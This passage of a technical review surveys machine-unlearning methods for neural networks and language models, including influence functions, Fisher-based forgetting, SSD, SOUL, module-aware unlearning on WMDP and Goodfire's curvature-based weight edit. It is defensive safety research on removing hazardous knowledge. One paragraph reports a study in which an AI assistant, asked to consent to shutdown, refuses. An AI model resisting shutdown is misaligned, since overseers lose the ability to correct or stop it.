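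The estimates were worse in deep networks. For the handwritten digit with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.95 in a network like Koh and Liang's and 0.24 in ResNet-50. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15. The accuracy of the estimates also varied between test images, and in the small digit network they were much more accurate for the most influential training images than for less influential ones.

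But retraining is a noisy standard. Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for two more passes through its data without removing anything, and the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68. A change of that size can hide the effect of removing a single photograph. They suggested testing groups of examples instead.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch with retraining into five parts. Two are errors in the estimate: it treats the response to a removal as linear, and it computes H⁻¹g only approximately. The other three arise because retraining and the estimate measure different things:

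- Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum.
- Damping keeps the estimate close to the current weights.
- If the original training stopped early, retraining continues it, and much of the resulting change has nothing to do with the missing example.

These three differences accounted for most of the mismatch on every task, including language modeling with a small transformer.

Bae and colleagues then worked out what influence functions do approximate. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For a model with cross-entropy loss and current weights w₀, it is the set of weights w that minimizes

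average KL divergence from the original outputs − (1/n) L(z, w) + (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖²

The first term keeps the model's outputs on its training data close to what they were, the second raises the loss on z, and the third keeps the weights near their current values, with λ as the damping constant. Bae and colleagues removed randomly chosen digits from the training data and measured how well influence estimates correlated with three versions of the true effect on test loss:

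| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates are therefore close to the PBRF but nearly useless for predicting what retraining would do. But Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

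Bae and colleagues argue that many applications, such as finding mislabeled examples, do not need an exact match to retraining. Unlearning does need one if the goal is removal. The PBRF is almost the same trade-off that McKinney and colleagues use to define output suppression. A developer can thus use an accurate influence estimate to work out how to suppress an output with a small change to the current weights, but the estimate is not evidence that the resulting model resembles one that never saw the text. Bae and colleagues also found that the error from treating the response as linear rose sharply as they removed more examples.

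### Influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the method to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest networks in earlier work had 300 million. The paper estimated how much more likely a given completion of a prompt would become if the training data contained one more copy of a particular passage.

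EK-FAC made the inverse practical to compute. To apply it, one expresses the gradient in terms of EK-FAC's eigenvectors, divides each part by its eigenvalue plus the damping constant, and converts the result back. Most of the remaining work is computing a gradient for every training passage. Grosse and colleagues shared this work across dozens of prompts at a time and, for most experiments, searched at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, a fraction of the training data. They also left out the attention layers.

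They compared EK-FAC's estimates with the PBRF on the smallest model. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older iterative method and much faster. Both did better than a plain dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature. They did not test how well the PBRF predicts the effects of real training.

The most influential passages changed with the size of the model. One prompt asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refused in the completion. In the 810-million-parameter model, the top passages only shared words with this exchange, such as "continue" and "existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the second was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. For a word problem about selling hair clips, a leading passage in the small model came from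 a lawsuit over elevator clips, while the large model's top passages contained worked mathematics problems.

In larger models, English training passages also influenced completions in other languages. Grosse and colleagues translated two prompts and their completions into Korean and Turkish, then measured how strongly the English passages that most influenced the originals also influenced the translations. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size. A forget set of English papers might therefore affect what a large model can produce in Korean, though these experiments did not involve unlearning.

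For simple facts, the most influential passages changed less with model size. For a prompt about how economists measure inflation, the top passages in both the smallest and the largest model mentioned the consumer price index. Word order mattered a great deal. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and estimated the influence of different ways of stating it. Sentences that named the office before the man strongly influenced the model's completion of the fact in that order. Reversing the order removed most of the influence, and what remained came only from the name. A forget set may therefore need texts that state each fact in both orders.

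The finding most relevant to unlearning is that influence was spread across many passages, with no single passage dominating. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. In the eight cases that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. They concluded that the model had learned these completions from many passages together.

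When the completion was a famous quotation, by contrast, the 100 most influential passages all contained it nearly word for word. A single copy could still have very little influence. The most influential passage for the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* had an influence of only 0.009, probably because the model had seen the sentence so often that one more copy added almost nothing.

### Attribution since 2025

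Recent work tries to reduce the computation that attribution requires and extend it to more of the training process. Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models, but developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) adapts EK-FAC influence to models with several stages of training. It also tests the effect of leaving out attention, using a language model with about 1.6 million parameters in the analyzed layers. Including attention raised the accuracy score from 0.523 to 0.612. The paper treats the lower score as good enough for large models, but the gap means a ranking without attention will miss some influential texts.

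The influence formula gives the same result if the training text and the model's answer switch places, so one can train on the answer and measure how the loss on each training text changes. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) do this in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, training the model slightly toward the answer and slightly away from it. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of influence. If the answer is hazardous, training the model away from it would itself be a crude form of unlearning.

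The gradients still take a lot of computation. *dattri-LLM* (2026), an attribution library, can store each gradient as its two factors, the input activations and the output gradients, when that takes less computation than multiplying them out. It runs 3.2 times as fast on average as the fastest existing libraries. Attribution to training data also cannot explain everything a deployed system produces. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that data can shape an answer through the prompt as well as through training. A hazardous detail may therefore have come from a document in the prompt.

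A text's high influence rank is not enough to decide what to do with it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next, and that attribution's distinctive value is explanation. Similar caution applies when choosing a forget set, because the texts that most influenced one hazardous answer may be a poor guide to the rest of the topic.

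### Why removing documents one at a time fails

Influence functions can rank the training texts behind a hazardous answer, which can help a developer find what a data filter missed. They also give the update direction H⁻¹g for the forget set, which McKinney and colleagues use in K-FADE. Neither tool allows developers to remove widely documented knowledge by undoing documents one at a time.

A model with one weight shows the difficulty. Let w be how strongly the model holds a fact. Suppose 100 documents state the fact and each adds a loss of ½(w − 1)², which pulls w toward 1, while the rest of training adds a loss of ½w², which pulls it toward 0. The total loss is lowest at w = 100/101, or about 0.990. Retraining without one of the documents gives 99/100, which is almost the same. An influence function would correctly estimate that removing any one document has almost no effect on w.

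Adding up the estimated effects of all 100 documents, about −0.0001 each, gives about −0.01, which predicts a weight of 0.98 after they are all removed. The correct weight is 0. The estimate is so far off because the 100 documents supply 100 of the 101 units of curvature, and the formula still includes that curvature after they are removed. If the Hessian is computed only on the remaining data, the curvature is 1 and the update gives exactly 0. This is a reason to measure curvature on the retain set, as McKinney and colleagues do, and to keep statements of the hazardous facts out of that set.

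A better Hessian cannot make up for documents that the developer fails to find. If a search finds 90 of the 100, even full retraining without those 90 leaves the weight at 10/11, or 0.91. Finding nine in ten documents would be exceptionally good for a laboratory technique that appears in textbooks, journal articles and online discussions, yet the model would still hold the fact almost as strongly as before. The developer therefore has to suppress the whole topic, including what the model learned from documents that nobody found.

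## Fisher-based forgetting: choosing individual weights to change

To suppress a whole topic, a developer could change only the weights that matter much more to that topic than to anything else. The simplest way to find them is to give each weight its own curvature score. Optimal Brain Damage scored weights using the diagonal of the Hessian. Several unlearning methods instead use the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to each weight. Because these methods all use only the diagonal, they ignore interactions between weights.

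### Fisher forgetting: hiding the forget set with noise

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) aimed for removal that would withstand inspection of the weights, as certified removal does. They proposed adding random noise to hide the slight difference between the network's weights and those of a network trained without the forget set.

Suppose a weight differs from its retrained value by a random error with variance σ². Adding noise with standard deviation s leaves at most σ²/2s² nats of detectable information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The noise also raises the loss on the retained data by about ½Fs², where F is the weight's Fisher value on that data. Fisher forgetting chooses s to minimize

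½Fs² + λσ²/(2s²)

where λ sets how much priority forgetting gets. Setting the derivative to zero gives s⁴ = λσ²/F, so the rule is

new weight = w + (λσ²/F)^¼ n

where n is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. A weight whose Fisher value is 10,000 times as large as another's receives a tenth as much noise.

The full version of the method first takes a Newton step toward the retrained weights, much like an influence-function update, and then adds the noise. Golatkar and colleagues left out the Newton step because they found the diagonal too crude for it in deep networks, though good enough to scale the noise. Without that step, the forget set affects the formula only through its exclusion from F, and the method works only if the retrained weights were already close to the original weights.

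Fisher forgetting was tested on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The aim was to make the classifier forget 100 images of one class. After Fisher forgetting, it misclassified 23.3% of those images, close to the 19.3% misclassified by a network retrained without them. But the noise also raised the error on the remaining training images from zero to 8.0% and the test error from 14.4% to 19.8%.

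They also measured how quickly each network relearned the forgotten data. In another test, they fine-tuned the network to raise its loss on an entire class. It then misclassified every image in the class, and its test error was close to that of a retrained network. Yet it relearned the class very quickly, which suggested that the information had stayed in the weights. Networks treated with Fisher forgetting took longer to relearn, which is evidence that the noise removed some information. But the mathematical guarantee is weak, because the upper bound on the remaining information was about 33,400 nats for the 100 images, compared with less than 1 nat in a simple linear classifier.

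### Selective Synaptic Dampening: shrinking specialized weights

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, use the forget set directly. Their method, SSD, computes two Fisher values for each weight, F_f on the forget set and F_D on all the training data, and applies the rule

if F_f > αF_D, new weight = βw, with β = min(λF_D/F_f, 1)

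Otherwise the weight stays the same. The threshold α determines how specialized a weight must be before SSD changes it, and λ (unrelated to the λ above) determines how much of the weight's value remains. A developer can compute F_D once and then discard the training data.

For example, suppose a weight of 0.8 has a Fisher value of 0.02 on all the data and 0.5 on the forget set. With the settings used in most of the experiments, α = 10 and λ = 1, SSD shrinks this weight because its forget-set value is 25 times its value on all the data, above the threshold of α = 10. SSD multiplies the weight by β = λ × 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, which reduces it to 0.032. If the weight's Fisher value on all the data were 0.1, the ratio would be only 5 and SSD would leave the weight at 0.8, even though it matters just as much to the forget set.

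In practice, SSD nearly deletes the weights it selects, although Foster and colleagues present shrinking as more gradual than pruning. At these settings, every selected weight loses at least 90% of its value. The face recognition settings, α = 50 and λ = 0.1, leave at most 0.2% of each selected weight's original value.

They compared it with Fisher forgetting on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights. The task was to forget the rocket class from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The membership column gives the share of forgotten images that an attack, using only the network's outputs, identified as training data.

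| Network | Accuracy on retained classes | Accuracy on rockets | Membership attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3% | 80.9% | 93.4% | n/a |
| Retrained without rockets | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 1,805 s |
| Fisher forgetting | 1.2% | 0% | 0.0% | 28,744 s |
| SSD | 74.5% | 0% | 2.2% | 120 s |

SSD changed only 1.7% of the weights. The researchers chose α and λ using the rocket class, but the same settings worked about as well for forgetting mushrooms. Fisher forgetting did far worse here than in Golatkar and colleagues' tests. Those tests used a smaller network, and the result depends on how much noise is added, so the collapse may partly reflect tuning.

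SSD was less accurate when the forgotten images resembled the retained ones. One test used it to remove pictures of the sea from ResNet-18 while keeping the broader class they belonged to. A network retrained without the sea pictures still assigned 91.5% of them to that class, because it had learned from similar scenes. After SSD, ResNet-18 assigned only 75.4% to it, so SSD had removed more than the sea pictures' own contribution. In a vision transformer, SSD removed too little, and the membership attack still flagged 82.2% of the pictures, compared with 66.0% after retraining.

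Hazardous biology is more like the sea class than the rocket class because it overlaps heavily with harmless biology. SSD protects any weight used for both, so it may leave much of the hazardous knowledge intact. Lowering α would change those weights but also damage the harmless biology.

### When single weights are the wrong unit

Even when two kinds of content are perfectly separable, a score for each weight can fail to separate them. Consider a model with two weights, in which the retained data depends only on their sum and the forget set only on their difference:

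F on retained data = [1  1]
                     [1  1]

F on forget set = [ 1  −1]
                  [−1   1]

Both weights have a Fisher value of 1 on both sets, so SSD treats neither as specialized and changes nothing. But raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes the model's output on the forget set but not on the retained data. The off-diagonal Fisher entries, which diagonal methods discard, are enough to find this change. McKinney and colleagues later compared diagonal methods with K-FADE, which keeps many of the interactions within each weight matrix.

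### SOUL: diagonal curvature in language models

An influence-function update is a single large step based on an approximation that gets worse with distance. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, replaced it with many small steps and recalculated the curvature along the way. They used Sophia, an optimizer designed for training language models, which updates each weight by

w ← w − η · clip(m / max(γh, ε), 1)

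Here m is a running average of the gradient, h is a running average of the weight's diagonal Gauss-Newton value, and η is the step size. Dividing by h gives larger steps to weights with low curvature. γ scales the curvature, ε prevents division by nearly zero, and clipping keeps each ratio between −1 and 1. SOUL moves down the gradient on the retain set and up the gradient on the forget set. Unlike SSD, it can change every weight, and curvature determines only how far each one moves.

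Jia and colleagues tested SOUL on TOFU, the task about invented authors, with the 7-billion-weight chat model LLaMA2-7B. The original model answered 85.25% of the forget-set questions correctly. Gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, reduced this to 72.75% with an ordinary optimizer and to 10.25% with SOUL. Accuracy on the retain set fell from 85.75% to 76.50% with the ordinary optimizer and to 72.25% with SOUL.

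SOUL's advantage nearly disappeared with a better training objective. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget-set answers as examples to avoid, and its penalty levels off once they become unlikely. With NPO, both optimizers lowered forget-set accuracy to 16.00%. Retain-set accuracy was 80.75% with the ordinary optimizer and 81.25% with SOUL.

In models fine-tuned on the Harry Potter books, SOUL also reduced overlap with the books' text. With gradient difference and long prompts, the overlap score for LLaMA2-7B fell from 3.50 to 0.63 with the ordinary optimizer and to 0.42 with SOUL.

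These results show output suppression. Asked about a forgotten author, the model trained with gradient difference and SOUL produced a string of opening parentheses, which a model that had never been trained on text about the author would be unlikely to do. The membership test also suggests suppression. A score of 0.5 means that a detector cannot tell training text from unseen text, and the score fell from 0.79 to 0.22. Reversing the detector's guesses would turn 0.22 into 0.78, so the forgotten text was about as easy to identify as before, although Jia and colleagues count any decrease as an improvement. Golatkar and colleagues had called this the Streisand effect, in which a clumsy attempt to hide data makes it more noticeable.

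Jia and colleagues did not test SOUL on WMDP, and they list larger models and robustness to a wide range of attacks as open questions.

### Module-aware unlearning on WMDP

*Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (Bao, Lou and colleagues, 2025) argues that single weights are too small a unit to select reliably. Its method instead selects modules, which are either attention heads, which move information between tokens, or neurons in the feed-forward layers. BERT-base, a small language model, has 110 million weights but only about 37,000 modules.

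MAPE-Unlearn multiplies the output of each module by a switch, which is 1 in the original model. It then uses a Taylor expansion to estimate how the loss would change if the switch were set to 0, much as Optimal Brain Damage does for a weight. The curvature term comes from the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix for the switches. A further search within each layer accounts for some interactions between modules. The method then freezes 90% of the modules and updates only the rest during unlearning.

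To test unlearning of hazardous knowledge, Bao and colleagues used Zephyr-7B, the model on which Li and colleagues had tested RMU. They compared ordinary gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set and uses no retain set, with two versions that updated only selected modules. One selected modules using MAPE-Unlearn's scores. The other, SURE, selected them by the size of their gradient on the forget set, without using curvature.

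| Method | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.65% | 44.49% | 58.45% |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 26.79% | 33.01% | 40.83% |
| Gradient ascent, modules chosen by SURE | 25.69% | 32.96% | 40.30% |
| Gradient ascent, modules chosen by MAPE-Unlearn | 27.26% | 31.91% | 41.45% |

All three brought biosecurity accuracy close to guessing and lowered MMLU scores by 17 or 18 points. Freezing all but the selected 10% of modules reduced the MMLU loss by less than one point, which suggests that the selected modules were not specific to hazardous knowledge.

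The training objective made much more difference than the choice of modules. With gradient difference, MMLU ended between 45% and 46% and biosecurity accuracy between 32% and 34%, whichever modules the method changed. With NPO, MMLU stayed near 49%, but biosecurity accuracy was still about 45%. RMU did far better than any of these in McKinney and colleagues' tests. It also changes only a small part of the model, but it doesn't use curvature to choose that part.

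Despite these results, hazardous knowledge may still be concentrated in particular parts of a model. MAPE-Unlearn's score relies on the empirical Fisher matrix and may have picked the wrong modules. The restricted version of gradient ascent also used a learning rate four times as high, so it could change each weight more, even though it changed fewer weights. Still, Bao and colleagues found no layer that was especially important for unlearning. In tests on BERT-base, choosing individual weights within the selected modules did not help either.

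Restricting the update may also make forgetting last longer. When Bao and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on part of the TOFU data, NPO's forgetting lasted if the method had updated only selected modules, but not if it had updated all the weights. They suggest that freezing most weights disrupts the routes by which the knowledge could return.

### Can researchers find where a model memorizes something?

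Methods that select weights assume that memorized content is concentrated somewhere. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this in image classifiers in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a random wrong label, which a network can reproduce only by memorizing it. Then, taking one image at a time, they switched off the neurons most important to it (whole channels, in convolutional layers) until the network changed its answer. This took an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one.

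Memorization was therefore concentrated in few neurons, but these were scattered across layers. Earlier studies had placed it in the last few layers. Maini and colleagues tested that idea by resetting one layer at a time and retraining it on only the correctly labeled images, while keeping the other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, even though the reset layer had not been retrained on those images. The other layers contained enough information to restore the memorized answers.

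They also found a way to decide in advance where a network memorizes. During training, one set of neurons was active for every image, and each image also had a few extra neurons that were active only for it and the few other images assigned to them. Switching off all the extra neurons after training cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7%. It also lowered accuracy on correctly labeled training images from 99.9% to 90.8%, mostly because of errors on unusual or ambiguous images. The extra neurons must be assigned before training, so the method cannot be used on a model that has already been trained.

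In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) ran two tests on language models. In the first, they made a model memorize a new sentence by fine-tuning a random 0.1% of the weight vectors in its feed-forward layers, where each vector belongs to one neuron. They then checked whether five methods could find those neurons. The best overall was Hard Concrete, a pruning method that searches for a small set of neurons sufficient to reproduce the sentence. When it selected 0.5% of the neurons in each layer, it found more than 80% of the right ones in three of four models, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

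The second test used passages that models had memorized during ordinary training, where nobody knows where in the model they are stored. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, switching off the 0.1% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected for a passage lowered accuracy on that passage by 29.2% and on other memorized passages by 3.8%. Switching off 0.5% lowered accuracy by 57.7% and 14.7%, respectively. The larger deletion was less specific, because damage to other passages grew proportionally more than damage to the selected one. Even then, the model predicted a good part of the selected passage correctly.

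Both studies used content that is easier to isolate than hazardous knowledge, because a wrong label belongs to one image and a recited passage has one wording.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and Bansal, 2023) found that a fact in a language model can be changed by editing weights in a different place from where existing methods located it. A successful edit shows that the chosen weights can control the answer, but the fact may be stored elsewhere. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) raises the same question about edits to a model's internal activations. So in unlearning, a lower WMDP score after changing selected weights is not evidence that those weights held the hazardous knowledge, because the change may only have blocked one route from the knowledge to the answer.

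## Goodfire's weight edit: removing low-curvature directions to stop recitation

Fisher-based methods such as SSD need a forget set to choose which weights to change. In October 2025, Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire published an edit that calculates what to delete without one. It removes the directions in weight space along which a model's average loss is flattest. Afterward the model recites far less memorized text, including text that wasn't used to set up the edit. The idea grew out of research on image classifiers, which had found that the loss around memorized examples is unusually sharply curved and so seemed to suggest the opposite approach.

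### Sharp curvature around single examples

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how sharply the loss on a single training image curves when the image changes slightly. They shifted the pixels a small distance in random directions, recorded how much the gradient changed, and averaged the result over all of training. In their clearest experiment, they gave random wrong labels to 1% of the images in MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and trained a network until it reproduced every label, which required memorizing the wrong ones.

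Mislabeled images usually had higher curvature than correctly labeled ones. When one of each was compared, the mislabeled image had the higher curvature 100.0% of the time in one test, 97.4% on CIFAR-10 and 90.9% on CIFAR-100. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the CIFAR figures fell to 92.9% and 84.3% respectively, slightly below those of an existing label-error detector that uses the network's predicted probabilities. Curvature also helped find real labeling mistakes. In a network trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature were duplicates with conflicting labels.

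Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, gave a partial mathematical explanation. They define an image's memorization score as the probability that a network gives the image its training label, minus the same probability for a network trained without that image. Under assumptions about how stable training is and how well it generalizes, they proved that the score is very likely to be at most

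(expected curvature at the image) / L + c

Here the curvature is measured on networks trained without the image, L is the largest possible loss, and c is the same for every image. Low curvature therefore limits memorization, but an image can have high curvature even if the network has not memorized it. The bound may also be loose, because c contains terms that grow with the number of training images. Memorization scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet rose roughly in line with curvature, which is better evidence of a link between curvature and memorization than the bound is.

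Both studies measured curvature with respect to the image, but an edit changes the weights. Merullo and colleagues consider this difference unimportant for their argument. There is a good reason to agree for a network's first layer, which multiplies the input by a weight matrix. Any small change to one input has the same effect as some change to that matrix, so if the loss on an image curves sharply when the image changes, it must also curve sharply for some change to the first layer's weights. This reasoning does not carry over directly to later layers, which are the ones Goodfire edits in language models.

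Per-example curvature is also less informative in some models. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in image-generating models, curvature averaged over many images indicated how much a model had memorized overall, but the curvature of a single image was a poor predictor of how often the model would copy it.

### Why memorized content looks flat on average

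Merullo and colleagues delete flat directions, although memorized examples can have sharp curvature, because they average the curvature over a large amount of text. Suppose a model has memorized each of a dataset's 1,000 passages using a separate direction. Along that direction, the curvature is 50 for the passage itself and zero for all the others. The model also has a direction that it uses for every passage, perhaps for grammar, with a curvature of 2 for each. For any one passage, its own direction is 25 times as sharp as the shared one. When averaged over the dataset, the curvature is only 0.05 along the passage's own direction but still 2 along the shared one, so the shared direction is 40 times as sharp.

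Averaging over many examples dilutes the sharp curvature that each one contributes. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* that curvature along a direction used by a single example shrinks by a factor of roughly the number of examples. Merullo and colleagues describe these sharp directions as largely canceling out in the average, but curvature in a Fisher matrix can't cancel, because each text adds either zero or positive curvature along every direction.

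This explanation implies an exception for popular text. If 100 of the 1,000 passages were copies of one quotation, the average curvature along its direction would be 5, so an edit that deletes flat directions would keep that direction.

Loss curvature can also be low on a passage because the model predicts it confidently. With cross-entropy loss, the curvature with respect to a token's raw output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99. A model that recites a passage usually gives each token a high probability, so a direction may have low average curvature either because few texts use it or because the model easily predicts the texts that do, and K-FAC's eigenvalues do not distinguish these cases.

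In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) offer some evidence that memorization uses otherwise idle directions. They trained image classifiers on partly mislabeled data and measured how many directions the last layer's gradients spread over. This number peaked at about 29 with correct labels and at about 97 with 60% of the labels wrong. They attribute the increase to gradients in directions that correctly labeled images use weakly or not at all. Of the 100 images that contributed most to the spread at its peak, between 69% and 96%, depending on the network and dataset, had artificially corrupted labels. However, the spread shrank again once the networks had learned the wrong labels, and Goodfire edits models after training.

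### The edit, step by step

The edit applies to the feed-forward blocks of a transformer, one weight matrix at a time:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens drawn from its training data. For each weight matrix W, record the input activations and output gradients, and compute K-FAC's matrices A and G from them. The gradients come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, so the text needs no labels.
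2. Find the eigenvectors v_j of A, with eigenvalues μ_j, and the eigenvectors u_i of G, with eigenvalues λ_i.
3. Rewrite W in terms of these eigenvectors. The coefficient of each pair is C_ij = u_iᵀWv_j, and W is the sum of all the components C_ij u_i v_jᵀ.
4. Rank the pairs by their estimated curvature, λ_i μ_j. Keep the highest-ranked pairs until their curvatures add up to 60% of the total.
5. Set all the other coefficients to zero and convert the matrix back to its original form.

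The edited matrix has the same shape as before, and the model needs no retraining.

A small share of the directions can hold 60% of the curvature. The four directions in the earlier example had curvatures of 8, 2, 2 and 0.5. The first has 64% of the total, so the edit keeps it and deletes the other three. The table adds each direction's coefficient, which the ranking leaves out. The last column is Optimal Brain Damage's estimate, ½λ_i μ_j C_ij², of how much deleting the direction would add to the loss.

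| Direction | Curvature | Coefficient | Goodfire's edit | Estimated cost of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ with v₁ | 8 | 1 | Keeps | 4 |
| u₁ with v₂ | 2 | 3 | Deletes | 9 |
| u₂ with v₁ | 2 | 2 | Deletes | 4 |
| u₂ with v₂ | 0.5 | 1 | Deletes | 0.25 |

By this estimate, the edit deletes the direction whose removal would raise the loss most and keeps one whose removal would raise it less. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and changing a coefficient from 3 to zero is not small. Bernstein and colleagues point out the same gap in the reasoning behind such edits, since curvature describes the loss close to the current weights, but deleting whole directions can move the weights a long way. They suggest that the model's outputs might still change little, but leave this for future work. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the edit works.

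Merullo and colleagues ran their main experiments on OLMo-2, a family of open language models whose training data is public, so researchers can check what the models recite. The 7-billion-weight model has 32 layers, each with three feed-forward matrices. They edited the gate and up projections, the two matrices that multiply the block's input, in layers 23, 24 and 25. They left the other 90 feed-forward matrices and all the attention weights unchanged.

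### Does memorized text use the flat directions?

Before editing the model, Merullo and colleagues compared its activations on memorized and ordinary text. They projected the activations entering the feed-forward block of layer 22 onto the eigenvectors of A, sorted by K-FAC curvature. Along the bottom 50% of eigenvectors, activations were on average 23.1% stronger for memorized text. Along the top 10%, they were 26% stronger for ordinary text, and the bands in between followed this trend.

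This supports the ranking, but ordinary text also activates the bottom half, though to a lesser degree, so deleting those directions should do some damage. The test uses only activations, so it does not show how much the output gradients in G contribute to the separation.

The separation was larger in an image classifier, where the top 10% of eigenvectors in the last layer responded more than twice as strongly to ordinary images as to memorized ones. Classifiers trained with more weight decay generally separated the two kinds of image more sharply, with a large jump at a weight decay of about 0.3. The edit may therefore work less well on models trained with different settings.

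### Recitation in OLMo-2

To find memorized text, Merullo and colleagues sampled passages from the training data and kept those where the model, given the first 64 tokens, correctly predicted each of the next 48. After discarding near-duplicates, they had 1,000 passages for the 7-billion-weight model. They used half to choose settings and half to measure the results. Many of the examples they print are web boilerplate, such as lists of HTML tags. They also collected 512 historical quotations whose last 8 tokens the model could supply, and used these only to measure results.

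Goodfire compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, a 2025 unlearning method that, unlike the edit, uses a forget set. BalancedSubnet learns a mask that switches individual feed-forward weights on or off to raise the loss on the memorized passages while keeping it low on other text. Goodfire also compared the edit with singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a weight matrix into rank-one components of different strengths. Deleting the weakest components requires neither curvature nor data.

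In the table, the fourth column counts quotations in which the model's continuation was at least 75% correct, including exact matches.

| Model and method | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Quotations at least 75% correct | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 19.04 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B, Goodfire's edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 22.84 |
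| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 22.49 |
| 1B, original | 98.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 23.19 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 66.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B, Goodfire's edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 39.9% | 26.53 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 48.5% | 26.94 |

All three methods nearly stopped the recitation of training passages, but only the two that delete directions had a large effect on the quotations. BalancedSubnet's mask learned to suppress passages like those in its forget set, which were largely boilerplate, so it might be expected to leave most famous quotations alone. Goodfire's edit was not optimized against particular passages, and in the larger model it cut recitation of quotations to about a quarter of BalancedSubnet's level. This is an advantage for a developer who wants to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text in general without listing every book.

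Goodfire's edit raised the larger model's perplexity by 20% and also impaired arithmetic and the recall of facts. Merullo and colleagues' claim that their edit achieves lower perplexity than BalancedSubnet holds only for the larger model. In the smaller one, BalancedSubnet's perplexity was lower, at 25.41 against 26.53. BalancedSubnet also changed the larger model's ranking of likely next tokens less. On a scale where 1 means no change, it scored 0.97, while Goodfire's edit and SVD both scored 0.91.

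After BalancedSubnet, the larger model often answered a memorized prompt by repeating the word "measure", which would reveal to an attacker that someone had tried to hide the passage. After Goodfire's edit, it usually produced fluent text with details that differed from the memorized passage.

Some of that text stays close to the original. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, the edited model moved Privet Drive to London, then continued with the book's wording. An exact-match test counts this as a success, but a near-copy of a hazardous procedure could be as useful as the original. Across all the training passages, turning the edited model's output into the original text took changes equal to about 70% of the passage's length, compared with 86% after BalancedSubnet.

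The edited 7-billion-weight model could also still continue the preamble to the US Constitution and the sentence about the quick brown fox, but not the witches' chant from *Macbeth*. One would expect this if text that appears in very many documents has higher average curvature. However, a handful of prompts is weak evidence, and Merullo and colleagues did not measure how often these texts occurred in the training data.

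### Changing the position of the prompt

An unlearning method may stop a model from reciting a passage when given one prompt but not another. In 2024 Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts devised a test for this that changes the prompt's position relative to the memorized passage. Merullo and colleagues ran a similar test and measured how many tokens of the passage the model reproduced exactly.

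| Method | Original prompts | Changed positions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
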